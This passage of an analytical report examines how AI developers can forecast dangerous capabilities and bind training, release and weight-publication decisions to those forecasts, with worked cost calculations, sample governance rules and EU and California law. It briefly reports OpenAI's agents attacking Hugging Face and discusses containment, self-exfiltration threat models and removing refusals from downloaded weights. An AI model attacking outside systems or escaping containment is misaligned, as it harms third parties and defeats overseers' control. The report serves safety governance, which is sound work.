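Forecasting new abilities is harder because people keep finding ways to get more out of the same model. OpenAI notes that the software around a model, which it calls a "harness", can change how the model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. Changes to the harness alone produced GPT-4 Turbo's large gains on the benchmark of software flaws.

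More computation per task can help an attacker even if nobody improves the software. Suppose a model succeeds at a cyberattack in one attempt out of 1,000. Testers who make 50 attempts have a 95% chance of seeing no success. An attacker who makes 3,000 has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, provided the attempts are independent and failed ones don't alert the victim. Testers should therefore report how many attempts they made and estimate how many an attacker could make.

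That number grows as prices fall. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40 for its successor later that year. If each of the 3,000 attempts cost $10 at the old prices, the total would fall from $30,000 to $9,600 at the new ones.

A developer can estimate these gains by retesting its older models with the newest tools. Suppose it finds that the odds of success on a dangerous task double every six months after release. If a new model succeeds 10% of the time today, its odds are 1 to 9. Its success rate would be only about 12% after six weeks, but 64% after two years, when the odds would be 16 to 9. How much the forecast matters therefore depends on how soon the developer can reverse its decision.

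The developer also has to forecast what its rivals will do, because holding back a model prevents less harm once a similar one is available elsewhere. Suppose releasing a model without safeguards would cause $200 million of expected damage a month. A six-month delay would prevent $1.2 billion of damage if no rival had such a model. If a rival released an equally dangerous model after four months, the delay would prevent at most $800 million.

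Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) contains a forecast of this kind, though without a probability. The company expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those developers might release them without safeguards against misuse. Three months later, OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. This does not prove the forecast wrong, because it was about many developers and OpenAI is only one. But anyone who had counted on six months without a comparable rival would have had too little time.

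### Releasing a model through a service

Developers that run a model on their own computers can restrict or withdraw it. In 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations with the government's approval. But withdrawing a model also takes it away from people using it to defend their systems.

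A forecast for this kind of release must cover the time until the next reassessment, plus the time needed to test the model and act on the result. If the developer reassesses the model every 30 days, needs 10 days to test it and needs 3 more to impose new restrictions, the forecast must cover 43 days. The developer should reassess sooner if it offers fine-tuning, cuts prices sharply or learns of a much better harness.

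The release committee can ask testers to measure the model with the best tools and a realistic attacker's budget, then add the gain they expect over those 43 days. If the result with safeguards in place stays below the dangerous level, the developer can release the model. The developer should also name someone who can restrict access without calling a meeting, and keep enough records to investigate misuse. Anthropic, for instance, keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor safety.

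Withdrawing a model after release does little against sudden, severe harm. It also can't undo distillation, in which competitors train their own models on the released model's answers. For these hazards, the committee should treat the release as permanent and require the safeguards to work from the first day.

### Staged access and Project Glasswing

A developer can also give a model to selected users first. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the programme on 7 April 2026, after some partners had already used the model for several weeks. Access went to named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and promised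 a public report within 90 days. It had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. On 6 October, Anthropic opened a broader programme in which security teams can apply for three levels of access, and moved the existing Glasswing members into one of those levels.

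Anthropic meanwhile worked on safeguards that would allow a wider release, and planned to try them first on a less dangerous Opus model. It now offers one underlying model under two names. Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block or limit dangerous uses, while vetted cybersecurity and biology researchers can use Mythos 5.2 with fewer restrictions. The safeguards barely lowered performance on one test of scientific work, where Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%.

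Staged access mainly helps by letting defenders start before attackers have a similar tool. By June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But nearly eight months after the launch, open-source maintainers had still not patched most of the flaws reported to them, and Astra had reached the Critical level less than five months after the launch. A developer planning such a programme should compare its expected lead over rivals with the time needed to install fixes, not to find flaws.

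Vetting is also slow. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. At 150 organisations every eight weeks, admitting even 100,000 would take about a century. Staged access can protect the most important systems, but most users will have to wait for safeguards that allow a general release.

Each new group also increases the chance that someone will misuse the model. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1% chance each month of gaining access through any one partner, and would then cause $100 million of damage. Each partner then adds $100,000 a month in expected harm. That risk is well worth taking to protect a water company that serves millions of people, but not to give access to a firm that would seldom use the model.

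The developer can therefore rank applicants by the harm an attack on them would cause, and admit them in rounds. Before each new round, it should check whether anyone misused the model in the last one and whether fixes are reaching users. The programme should end when the safeguards are good enough for general release, or when similar models are so widely available that the restrictions no longer protect anyone. The forecast has to cover the time until one of those happens, which Anthropic estimated at 6 to 12 months.

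Governments may want staged access too. *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* (Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati) reports that the US government asked for a staggered release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns. Companies were becoming unsure how the government wanted to review models before release. A developer that plans its access levels in advance can respond to such a request without designing a programme in the last week before release.

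### Publishing the weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can keep running it privately, fine-tuning it to stop refusing requests, and giving it better tools for as long as they like. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot delete the copies. It also loses the records it could use to see how people are misusing the model.

The forecast therefore has to cover every improvement that people will make until the model no longer adds to the danger. That may take years, until equally capable weights are freely available from someone else or defenders have adapted. In the earlier illustration, a model with a 10% success rate might pass a 20% limit if the developer offers it as a service and reassesses it every few weeks, but it would fail if the developer had to plan for the 64% it could reach in two years.

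Publishing also has real benefits. Researchers can examine the model closely, and companies can adapt it and run it without sending their data to the developer. These benefits have to outweigh the extra risk of being unable to undo the decision. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will find a way within three years to make the model cause a $10 billion loss. If it runs as a service, the developer has an 80% chance of noticing and restricting it in time, so the expected loss is

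0.1 × 0.2 × $10 billion = $200 million.

If the weights are public, nobody can restrict the model and the expected loss is $1 billion. Publishing is worthwhile only if its benefits exceed those of the service by at least $800 million. If a rival has already published an equally dangerous model, the difference is much smaller, because the attacker could use the rival's model instead.

Since waiting preserves the choice, a developer considering publication could proceed as follows:

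1. Offer the model as a service for six to twelve months, and measure how much better it becomes with new tools and larger budgets.
2. Have experts fine-tune a copy to remove its refusals, and test that copy for dangerous abilities. Filters that run on the developer's computers should not count, because they will not protect a downloaded copy.
3. Estimate how capable that copy could become before equally capable weights are available elsewhere. The committee should use a figure that the model is unlikely to exceed, for example one with only a 5% chance of being too low.
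4. Publish only if the model would remain below the dangerous level at that figure, or if the benefits outweigh the extra harm that publication would cause.

If forecasters cannot give a useful range for the third step, the developer should keep the model on its own computers and repeat the assessment later. In the meantime, outside researchers can study the model there under supervision, which provides some of the benefit of publication without an irreversible release.

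## Whether forecasts see far enough for each decision

Approving another month of RL requires a forecast covering about 40 days, while publishing a model's weights requires one covering years. Developers have had some success forecasting a month or two ahead. Two years ahead, forecasters can predict the general direction of AI progress, but they can't reliably predict the year in which a particular ability will arrive.

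### How error grows with distance

Forecasters extrapolate METR's time horizon more often than any other measure of AI progress. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It has an AI model attempt each task six times, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. This figure describes how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it.

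If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows in t months by a factor of

2^(t/d).

A disagreement about d therefore matters little over three months and a great deal over two years.

| Months ahead | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months | Fastest divided by slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.3 |
| 10 | 6.9-fold | 5.7-fold | 2.7-fold | 2.5 |
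| 24 | 102-fold | 64-fold | 11-fold | 9.4 |

The seven-month figure comes from METR (2026) and covers 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a work week.

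Other analyses give similar or slightly slower rates. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* used earlier data and found a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. On a separate benchmark, *WeirdML Time Horizons* found 4.8 months (3.8 to 5.8). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The estimate may still be biased, because the people who attempted the hardest tasks may also have been the most skilled.

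The horizon grows 90-fold in two years if it doubles every 3.7 months, and 26-fold if it doubles every 5.1 months. Over three months, it grows 1.8-fold at the faster rate and 1.5-fold at the slower one.

The current horizon is less certain than its growth rate. ErnestScribbler found that a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too high or too low. That is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress at the current rate, so a forecaster who knew the trend perfectly could still be that far off about when models will be able to do a real job of a given length. In short-range forecasts, this error is larger than the uncertainty in the trend, but the two are about equal at two years.

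Measurements of single models are also rough. In January 2026, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A larger set of tasks narrowed the interval, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. By May, 14 months after publishing the first version of the test, METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. It has since added longer tasks. A test can easily become unreliable before the end of the two-year forecast it was meant to check.

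A longer horizon also doesn't translate directly into danger. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, so a good forecast for software may be a poor one for biology.

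### Two forecasts that progress overtook

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, held the record at 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release on 9 November. Epoch AI had measured the earlier trend at about 14 points a year, so the expected rise over those 67 days was

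14 × 67/365 ≈ 2.6 points.

The record rose 2.4 points more than that, which is about two months of progress. Someone extending the trend on 3 September would have expected a score of 174 in the second week of January.

Bogaart and colleagues point out that Fable's score is only one data point. A record also rises in jumps, because it can change only when somebody releases a model. But a new method of calculating the index moved the scores of strong models by only about one point on average, so the method probably doesn't explain Fable's jump. Safeguards planned around this trend should allow for a surprise of at least two months, even when the forecast covers only two or three months.

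A forecast for a longer period missed by more. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted the longest time horizon of any model at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. She explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already allowed for growth somewhat faster than the long-run trend. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

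If GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a work week means 40 hours, Astra had already reached the top of Cotra's range when it was released in September. At the steady rate of growth needed to get from Opus 4.5's five hours to her median, horizons would not have reached 40 hours until May 2027, so Astra was about eight months early. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks between measuring the two models. But even if Astra's true horizon were 20 hours, it would have been more than two months early.

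### Warnings with known dates

A few forecasts can be compared with what happened next. OpenAI had been saying since February 2025 that its models were close to reaching the High level in biology, and it repeated the warning in June. ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology, came out on 17 July, about five months after the first warning and one month after the June one. The required safeguards were in place at release. Anthropic needed at least seven months for its own classifiers, so OpenAI had probably begun work on its safeguards well before June.

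OpenAI gave about two months' notice in cybersecurity. On 10 December 2025, it announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level. It released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and, as a precaution, treated the model as High without firm proof that it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI had protections against misuse ready, but not containment for its own agents, as the attack on Hugging Face showed in July.

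Both warnings were correct, but the company that issued them could see its next model in training and controlled the release date. The warnings show that a developer can foresee crossing a threshold one or two months ahead, but not that an outsider could, or that anyone could before the model exists.

In November 2025, after evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged that neither this model nor another six months of development on the existing trend was likely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research or by acting and copying itself out of human control. No such catastrophe is known from those six months, but this is weak evidence of METR's skill, since a catastrophe was unlikely anyway. The six-month limit is useful because it shows when the judgement needs replacing. It passed in May 2026, two months before OpenAI discovered its agents attacking Hugging Face, so a gate relying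 on the judgement would have required a new one by then.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a longer record, with errors in both directions. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI takes over all coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. At 65%, an event forecast for 24 months ahead takes 37 months.

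The group then moved its dates earlier. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change and somewhat more confidence. But 86 days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo, the boldest of the forecasters, had previously given such AI only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

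The main reason for the change was METR's 11-week study of Anthropic. 凤凰网 reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's models had improved on an internal index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current increase in speed. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

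The August forecast may not have been as wrong as this suggests. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how difficult it assumed the test questions were. At 1.1, there would be hardly any speed-up to explain. METR also called the 80% a guess.

| Forecast | Made | Distance | Outcome | Were safeguards ready? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: models approaching High in biology | June 2025 | 1 month | Correct | Yes |
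| METR: no catastrophe likely on the existing trend | November 2025 | 6 months | Nothing known against it | Not put to the test |
| OpenAI: next models could be High in cybersecurity | December 2025 | 2 months | Treated as correct | Against misuse, yes; containment, no |
| Cotra: 24-hour horizon at the end of the year | January 2026 | 11½ months | Passed by September | Not tied to a safeguard |
| Anthropic: many developers with models like Mythos | June 2026 | 6 to 12 months | Still open | No: most reported flaws in open-source software unfixed |
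| AI Futures Project: under 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up | August 2026 | 3 months | Probably happened | No, according to the forecasters |

One early sign suggests that Anthropic's forecast may come true. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a model with published weights, studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It failed against Chrome, and success at this one kind of attack doesn't mean it matches Mythos overall.

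A forecast can be too vague to date an event and still settle a decision. The methods in the November update give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 for AI able to replace the best researchers, or roughly 3 to 19 months away. If that AI will need weight security that takes 30 months to build, the developer should already have started, whichever date is right. For a safeguard that takes ten months, the earliest date leaves the developer seven months late and the latest leaves about nine months to spare. A more precise forecast would change what the developer does only for the ten-month safeguard.

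### Waiting for a demonstration instead

Given errors this large, a developer might prefer to ignore forecasts and act once a model has shown a dangerous ability. RAND's review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommends basing safety and security measures mainly on demonstrated capabilities. It treats growth in computing power and investment as robust signals but gives its lowest rating to predictions of specific years. Nobody can check how well a forecaster predicts something that has never happened. An earlier analysis of 95 AI predictions, cited in the review, could not distinguish experts' forecasts from non-experts'.

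Acting too early also has drawbacks. Money spent on a remote danger cannot be spent on a present one, and premature rules may favour large companies that can afford to comply. The review warns that people can justify almost any precaution by pointing to an unlikely catastrophe. The cost-loss rule has the same problem when losses are enormous.

The review suggests watching for concrete signs, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research, but advises against tying automatic responses to them. People find it hard to define a threshold beforehand, and then disagree about what it means when AI crosses it. AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and none of them alone changed policy dramatically.

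Demonstrations can also be hard to date. If Astra's horizon was one work week in September and doubles every 3.6 months, a model should manage two-week tasks half the time by late December 2026. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task length was 33 times what AI could handle in real work at OpenAI and 41 times what it could handle at Google. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at that rate. So a model might manage two-week tasks on a benchmark in December 2026, but not in ordinary work until mid-2028.

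The benchmark date is the safer one to use for a cyber gate, because an attacker can usually tell at once whether a break-in has worked, whereas office work often requires judgement about what a good result would be.

Waiting for a demonstration fails when building the safeguard takes longer than the time left before first exposure. If tests reveal a biological danger two months before release and the developer needs 20 months to build classifiers, the developer has to delay release by 18 months, and few companies would willingly hold a finished model for that long.

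For RL, there may be no time left. When OpenAI found in August 2026 that Astra might be Critical, the model was already training. Barnett and Thiergart note that a developer can still withhold a finished model that criminals could misuse, whereas a misaligned model could do harm during training. They conclude that tests can show the latest point at which someone has to act, which may be too late to start preparing.

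RAND's review partly accepts this. It advises governments to plan security around the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared is worse than building too early. It also warns that many preparations would not be finished in time on the shortest timelines, and recommends starting them immediately.

Developers can use both kinds of evidence if they separate the decision to start building a safeguard from the decision to switch it on. A forecast or a demonstrated precursor is enough to start building. Once the safeguard exists, the developer can use a measurement to decide whether it needs to be applied, and waiting for that measurement no longer causes a delay. Anthropic came close to this with its ASL-3 protections.

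### The schedule with researched durations

Figures from developers suggest a shorter schedule than the earlier 26-month example, with a 15-month wait for chips (based on Anthropic's usual lead times), two months of pre-training (based on published runs), and two months of staff use (based on the time Mythos Preview spent inside Anthropic). Developers have not published comparable figures for RL, so this schedule keeps the earlier assumption of three months. The developer then signs for the chips in month 0, starts pre-training in month 15 and RL in month 17, allows staff use in month 20, and releases the model in month 22.

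The preparation times are also closer to experience. Protection against misuse gets 20 months, the upper end of Anthropic's range. Containment gets three months, because OpenAI's roughly 50 days of work on it left flaws. Monitoring for staff use gets three months and high-level weight security gets 30 months, but both figures are still assumptions.

All times in the table are in months unless it says otherwise.

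| Decision | Safeguard and month due | Reach | Preparation | Warning needed | Forecast must cover | Forecast quality at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the compute contract (month 0) | High-level weight security, 17 | 17 | 30 | 13 | 30 | Poor: direction only |
| Start pre-training (15) | Protection against misuse, 22 | 7 | 20 | 13 | 20 | Poor: can be a year out |
| Start RL (17) | Containment and monitoring, 17 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Fair: allow for a two-month surprise |
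| Continue RL (monthly) | Updated safety document, at each renewal | 0 | 10 days | 10 days | 40 days | Fair for abilities already under test, unproven for new ones |
| Allow staff use (20) | Monitoring of staff use, 20 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Fair: early checkpoints help |
| Release as a service (22) | Protection against misuse, 22 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | Poor for starting the work; the final decision can use measurements |
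| Publish the weights (22 or later) | None that lasts | 0 | Not applicable | Not applicable | 24 or more | Poor |

The row for continuing RL assumes 30-day approvals, as before.

In both the pre-training and release rows, work on misuse protection has to start in month 2, just after the developer signs the contract. If the work takes only seven months, it can start in month 15, on the day pre-training begins. A developer that already has working classifiers may need only a few days or weeks to adjust them, and can wait for tests of the finished model. What the developer has already built therefore largely determines whether the release gate depends on a 20-month forecast.

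A two-month surprise is manageable in the rows with a three-month forecast. Suppose the developer expects a model to be able to defeat ordinary containment by the end of RL, in month 20. If the model can do so two months early, in month 18, containment planned for month 20 would be two months late, but containment due in month 17 would be ready. Where a safeguard's deadline is based on a forecast of an ability rather than the start of a stage, the developer should begin the work at least two months earlier than the forecast suggests.

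The 30-month forecast for weight security has no such margin. At the current rate, the time horizon would grow about 320-fold in that time, from a work week to more than six years of human work. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, or what a model with such a horizon could do. The forecast can still support the simpler claim that a foreign state will probably want to steal the model, which may be enough to justify starting the security work. But someone who needs to know whether the model will be High or Critical in month 17 won't get a useful answer before the contract.

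### If safeguards take twice as long or progress doubles in speed

If preparation takes twice as long, the work has to start earlier. Doubling the speed of progress doesn't change how many months of warning there are, as long as the developer keeps to its schedule, but AI changes more in that time. Such a speedup is plausible, since METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled. However, the 3.6-month doubling time may already include some of that acceleration, so halving it further to 1.8 months is a stress test, not a prediction.

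| Decision | Warning now | Warning if safeguards take twice as long | Growth in task length over the forecast, now | The same if progress doubles in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the compute contract | 13 months | 43 months | 320-fold | 100,000-fold |
| Start pre-training | 13 months | 33 months | 47-fold | 2,200-fold |
| Start RL | 3 months | 6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Continue RL | 10 days | 20 days | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
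| Allow staff use | 3 months | 6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Release as a service | 20 months | 40 months | 47-fold | 2,200-fold |
| Publish the weights | Not applicable | Not applicable | At least 100-fold | At least 10,000-fold |

If misuse protection takes 40 months instead of 20, work on it has to start 18 months before the developer signs the compute contract. If weight security takes 60 months, work has to start more than three and a half years before the contract. No forecaster could name the model the safeguard is for that early, so the developer would have to build it as a standing precaution or accept a long delay.

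At double speed, the trend gives no practical guidance for the contract and very little for pre-training. The largest figures in the last column show this, but they are not predictions. A task 100,000 times as long as a work week would take one person about 2,000 years, and nobody has tested what such a number means.

Forecasts work better for the later gates. If AI progress doubled in speed, a three-month forecast made before RL would have to span as much progress as a six-month forecast does today. If containment also took six months, the forecast would have to span a tenfold increase in task length, which is about what a year brings now. Cotra's forecast covered slightly less than a year and fell well short. In that case, a developer should no longer rely on the forecast to time its containment work, and should not start RL until tests show that the containment works.

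A developer has little control over how fast the field progresses, but it can shorten its own preparation. If the pace of progress doubled and the developer cut containment work from three months to six weeks, the forecast would still have to cover only a 1.8-fold increase.

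## Making a forecast bind the people who decide

In November 2026, Anthropic put off the pre-training of its next model until January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Anthropic set this condition and will judge whether it has met it. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished pre-training other models and would have spent those weeks on later training anyway. Outsiders can't tell, but they could if Anthropic had published a rule beforehand and let someone else check it.

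Such a rule has to settle six things before anyone knows the forecast: who makes it, the exact question and its date, the probability that triggers action, what happens if the forecasters disagree, who may override the result, and how work resumes. If executives settle any of these afterwards, they can pick the answer that lets the run go ahead.

### A sample rule for starting pre-training

This rule follows the schedule with researched durations, in which pre-training starts in month 15 and RL runs from month 17 to month 20. It covers one hazard, Critical cyber capability.

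1. **Forecasters.** Five outsiders make the forecast. An independent fund pays them a fixed fee, and none of them owns shares in the developer.
2. **Question and date.** "Will any model descended from this run reach Critical cyber capability by the end of month 20?" The forecasters use the definition in force when they receive the question, and submit their answers in month 13 without seeing one another's. A named testing group later decides the outcome, and counts it as "yes" if it cannot rule the capability out.
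3. **Trigger.** An administrator drops the highest and lowest probabilities and averages the other three. If the average is 5% or more, pre-training may not start until an outside reviewer confirms that the weights will have the promised security. RL may not start until the containment has withstood a two-week attack by hired experts.
4. **Default.** If a forecast is missing, or the forecasters cannot agree on what the question means, the conditions apply.
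5. **Override.** Only the board's safety committee may lift the conditions, by a unanimous vote and for one run. It must publish its reasons before the run starts.
6. **Resumption.** Work resumes when the reviewer confirms that the developer has met the conditions. The developer may ask for one new forecast after 60 days if it has changed its plans, for example by cutting the amount of RL. The conditions then lapse only if the new figure is below 3%.

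The 5% comes from the cost-loss rule. Suppose the conditions cost $125 million on average, mostly through delay. Without them, a Critical model would have a 5% chance of causing a $100 billion loss, and the conditions would prevent half of that. If the model does turn out to be Critical, they save

0.05 × 0.5 × $100 billion = $2.5 billion

on average, so they are worth their cost when the chance of a Critical model exceeds 125/2,500 = 5%. A developer with other costs should use another figure, but has to calculate it before the forecasts come in.

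Dropping the highest and lowest answers prevents any one forecaster from deciding the result. If the five answers are 1%, 2%, 3%, 12% and 15%, the average of the middle three is 5.7% and the conditions apply. If four people answer 1% and one answers 30%, the average of the middle three is 1% and the conditions don't apply. A plain average in the second case would be 6.8%, which would let one person hold up the run.

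The limit on new forecasts stops the developer from repeating the forecast until it gets the answer it wants. Suppose a fair estimate is slightly above 5%, but each new round has a 30% chance of coming in below 5% by luck. With three more rounds, the developer would have a 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% chance of avoiding the conditions.

If the board has no lawful way to make an exception to the rule, it may abolish the rule the first time it badly wants one. With a published override, the rule stays in place and people can see who set it aside.

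Month 13 leaves four months before RL, enough for the three months of containment work. That is far too late to start building high-level weight security, so the developer should promise a level it has already been building. Otherwise the first alarm could delay the run for years, and the committee would almost certainly override it.

### Forecasters who gain from a low number

A forecaster who wants the developer's next contract has a reason to answer 4% instead of 8%. Paying for accuracy does little to change this. One common method charges the forecaster a penalty of K(p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is q but states p expects to lose an extra

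K(p − q)²,

so honesty pays if nothing else is at stake. But if K is $10,000, answering 4% when you believe 8% costs an extra 10,000 × 0.04² = $16. A forecaster who would lose a $10,000 contract by triggering a hold can easily afford that. The fund therefore has to remove the conflict of interest, because a bonus for accuracy won't outweigh it.

Bias would show as answers that cluster just under 5%, or as forecasters who disappear from the panel after giving higher ones. A single forecast can't reveal it, so the panel should also forecast lesser abilities that will be easy to check. If the panel gives 20 independent abilities a 4% chance each and those forecasts are accurate, the chance that four or more appear is below 1%.

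Outsiders are less dependent on the developer, but they know less because they can't see its next model in training. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, as bank supervisors sometimes have. Evaluators with that access could give the panel evidence that the training team might leave out.

### Definitions that change as a model gets close

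A developer can also avoid a trigger by changing what counts as dangerous. A change made shortly before a model would have crossed the threshold is a warning sign. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it activated ASL-3. The change may have been sensible, but outsiders could not tell whether it improved the standard or just made it easier to meet.

One company may even have two definitions of severe harm in force at once. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company publishes to comply with Californian and EU law, defines severe harm as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The threshold in its Preparedness Framework is far higher. A rule that referred only to "severe harm" would leave executives to choose between the two definitions.

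OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a new tier by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This lets staff weigh conflicting tests, but two honest committees could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. The company has partly addressed this problem by treating a model as having reached the new tier when it could not rule that out. The sample rule makes that practice mandatory and gives the decision to an outside testing group.

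The developer should keep the same definition from the day the forecasters receive their question until testers settle the outcome. New wording can apply to runs that start at least six months later. For one model, testers should publish results under both the old and new wording, so readers can see whether the change would have let that model pass.

### Runs divided into smaller ones

Suppose a developer splits a project into four runs, each starting from the last one's final checkpoint, and the forecasters give each run a 4% chance of producing a Critical model. No run reaches the 5% trigger. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one run produces such a model is

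1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 15%.

Signs that a developer has split a run to stay under the limit include a series of runs just below it, shared checkpoints, and more chip time than the declared runs could have used. An auditor can find the excess chip time by comparing the developer's total computing with its list of runs. The sample rule removes most of the benefit of splitting a run because it covers all models descended from that run.

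A developer could also extend the run. If RL continues into month 22, the forecast for month 20 no longer covers it, so any extension or large addition of tools should require a new forecast.

### False alarms

Most alarms under this rule will be false. If the forecasts that trigger it are calibrated and average 8%, the capability will fail to appear after 92% of them. The chance that ten alarms in a row are all false is 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 43%, so such a streak would not prove that the forecasters exaggerate, though it would probably frustrate the people waiting to start their runs.

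Signs of lost trust would include more overrides, faster and less thorough reviews, and engineers putting off safeguards because they expect the alarm to prove false. The developer should say in advance how many false alarms it expects, and keep the response small enough to be worthwhile at that rate. It should raise the trigger only at a yearly review of all the forecasts, not right after a disruptive hold.

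The question also has to be about capability rather than harm, because a working safeguard would make a forecast of harm look wrong. The rule delays runs without cancelling them, so testers can usually find out later whether the capability appeared.

### What the law requires before release

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The example run of 8 × 10²⁶ operations is 80 times the threshold, so its developer would know before training began that the run would cross it. But the developer does not need the Commission's approval for the run, and the notice concerns computation rather than what the model may be able to do.

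The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a capability forecast. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They define tiers of systemic risk and estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier that any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. They also agree to continue developing, using or offering a model only if its risks are acceptable. If they can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable, they must act before proceeding.

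That last commitment links a forecast to a decision, but without a probability or an outside forecaster. The developer decides what it can reasonably foresee. It still has a reason to be careful, because the Act lets the Commission fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning and RL count towards that total, so a developer can't keep a model under the threshold by moving some of its compute into those stages. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, including from their own use of a model, and how they review safeguards when deciding on release or extensive internal use. They must also publish a report on each new model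 by the time they release it, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use.

SB 53 sets no threshold, but it lets the state penalise a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. A company could therefore make the sample rule legally enforceable by putting it in that framework. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, far less than the $199 million that a 12-day pause cost in the earlier example, so the amount alone would not deter a company. The company could also amend the framework, though it would have to publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) notes that how California applies the law could influence other governments.

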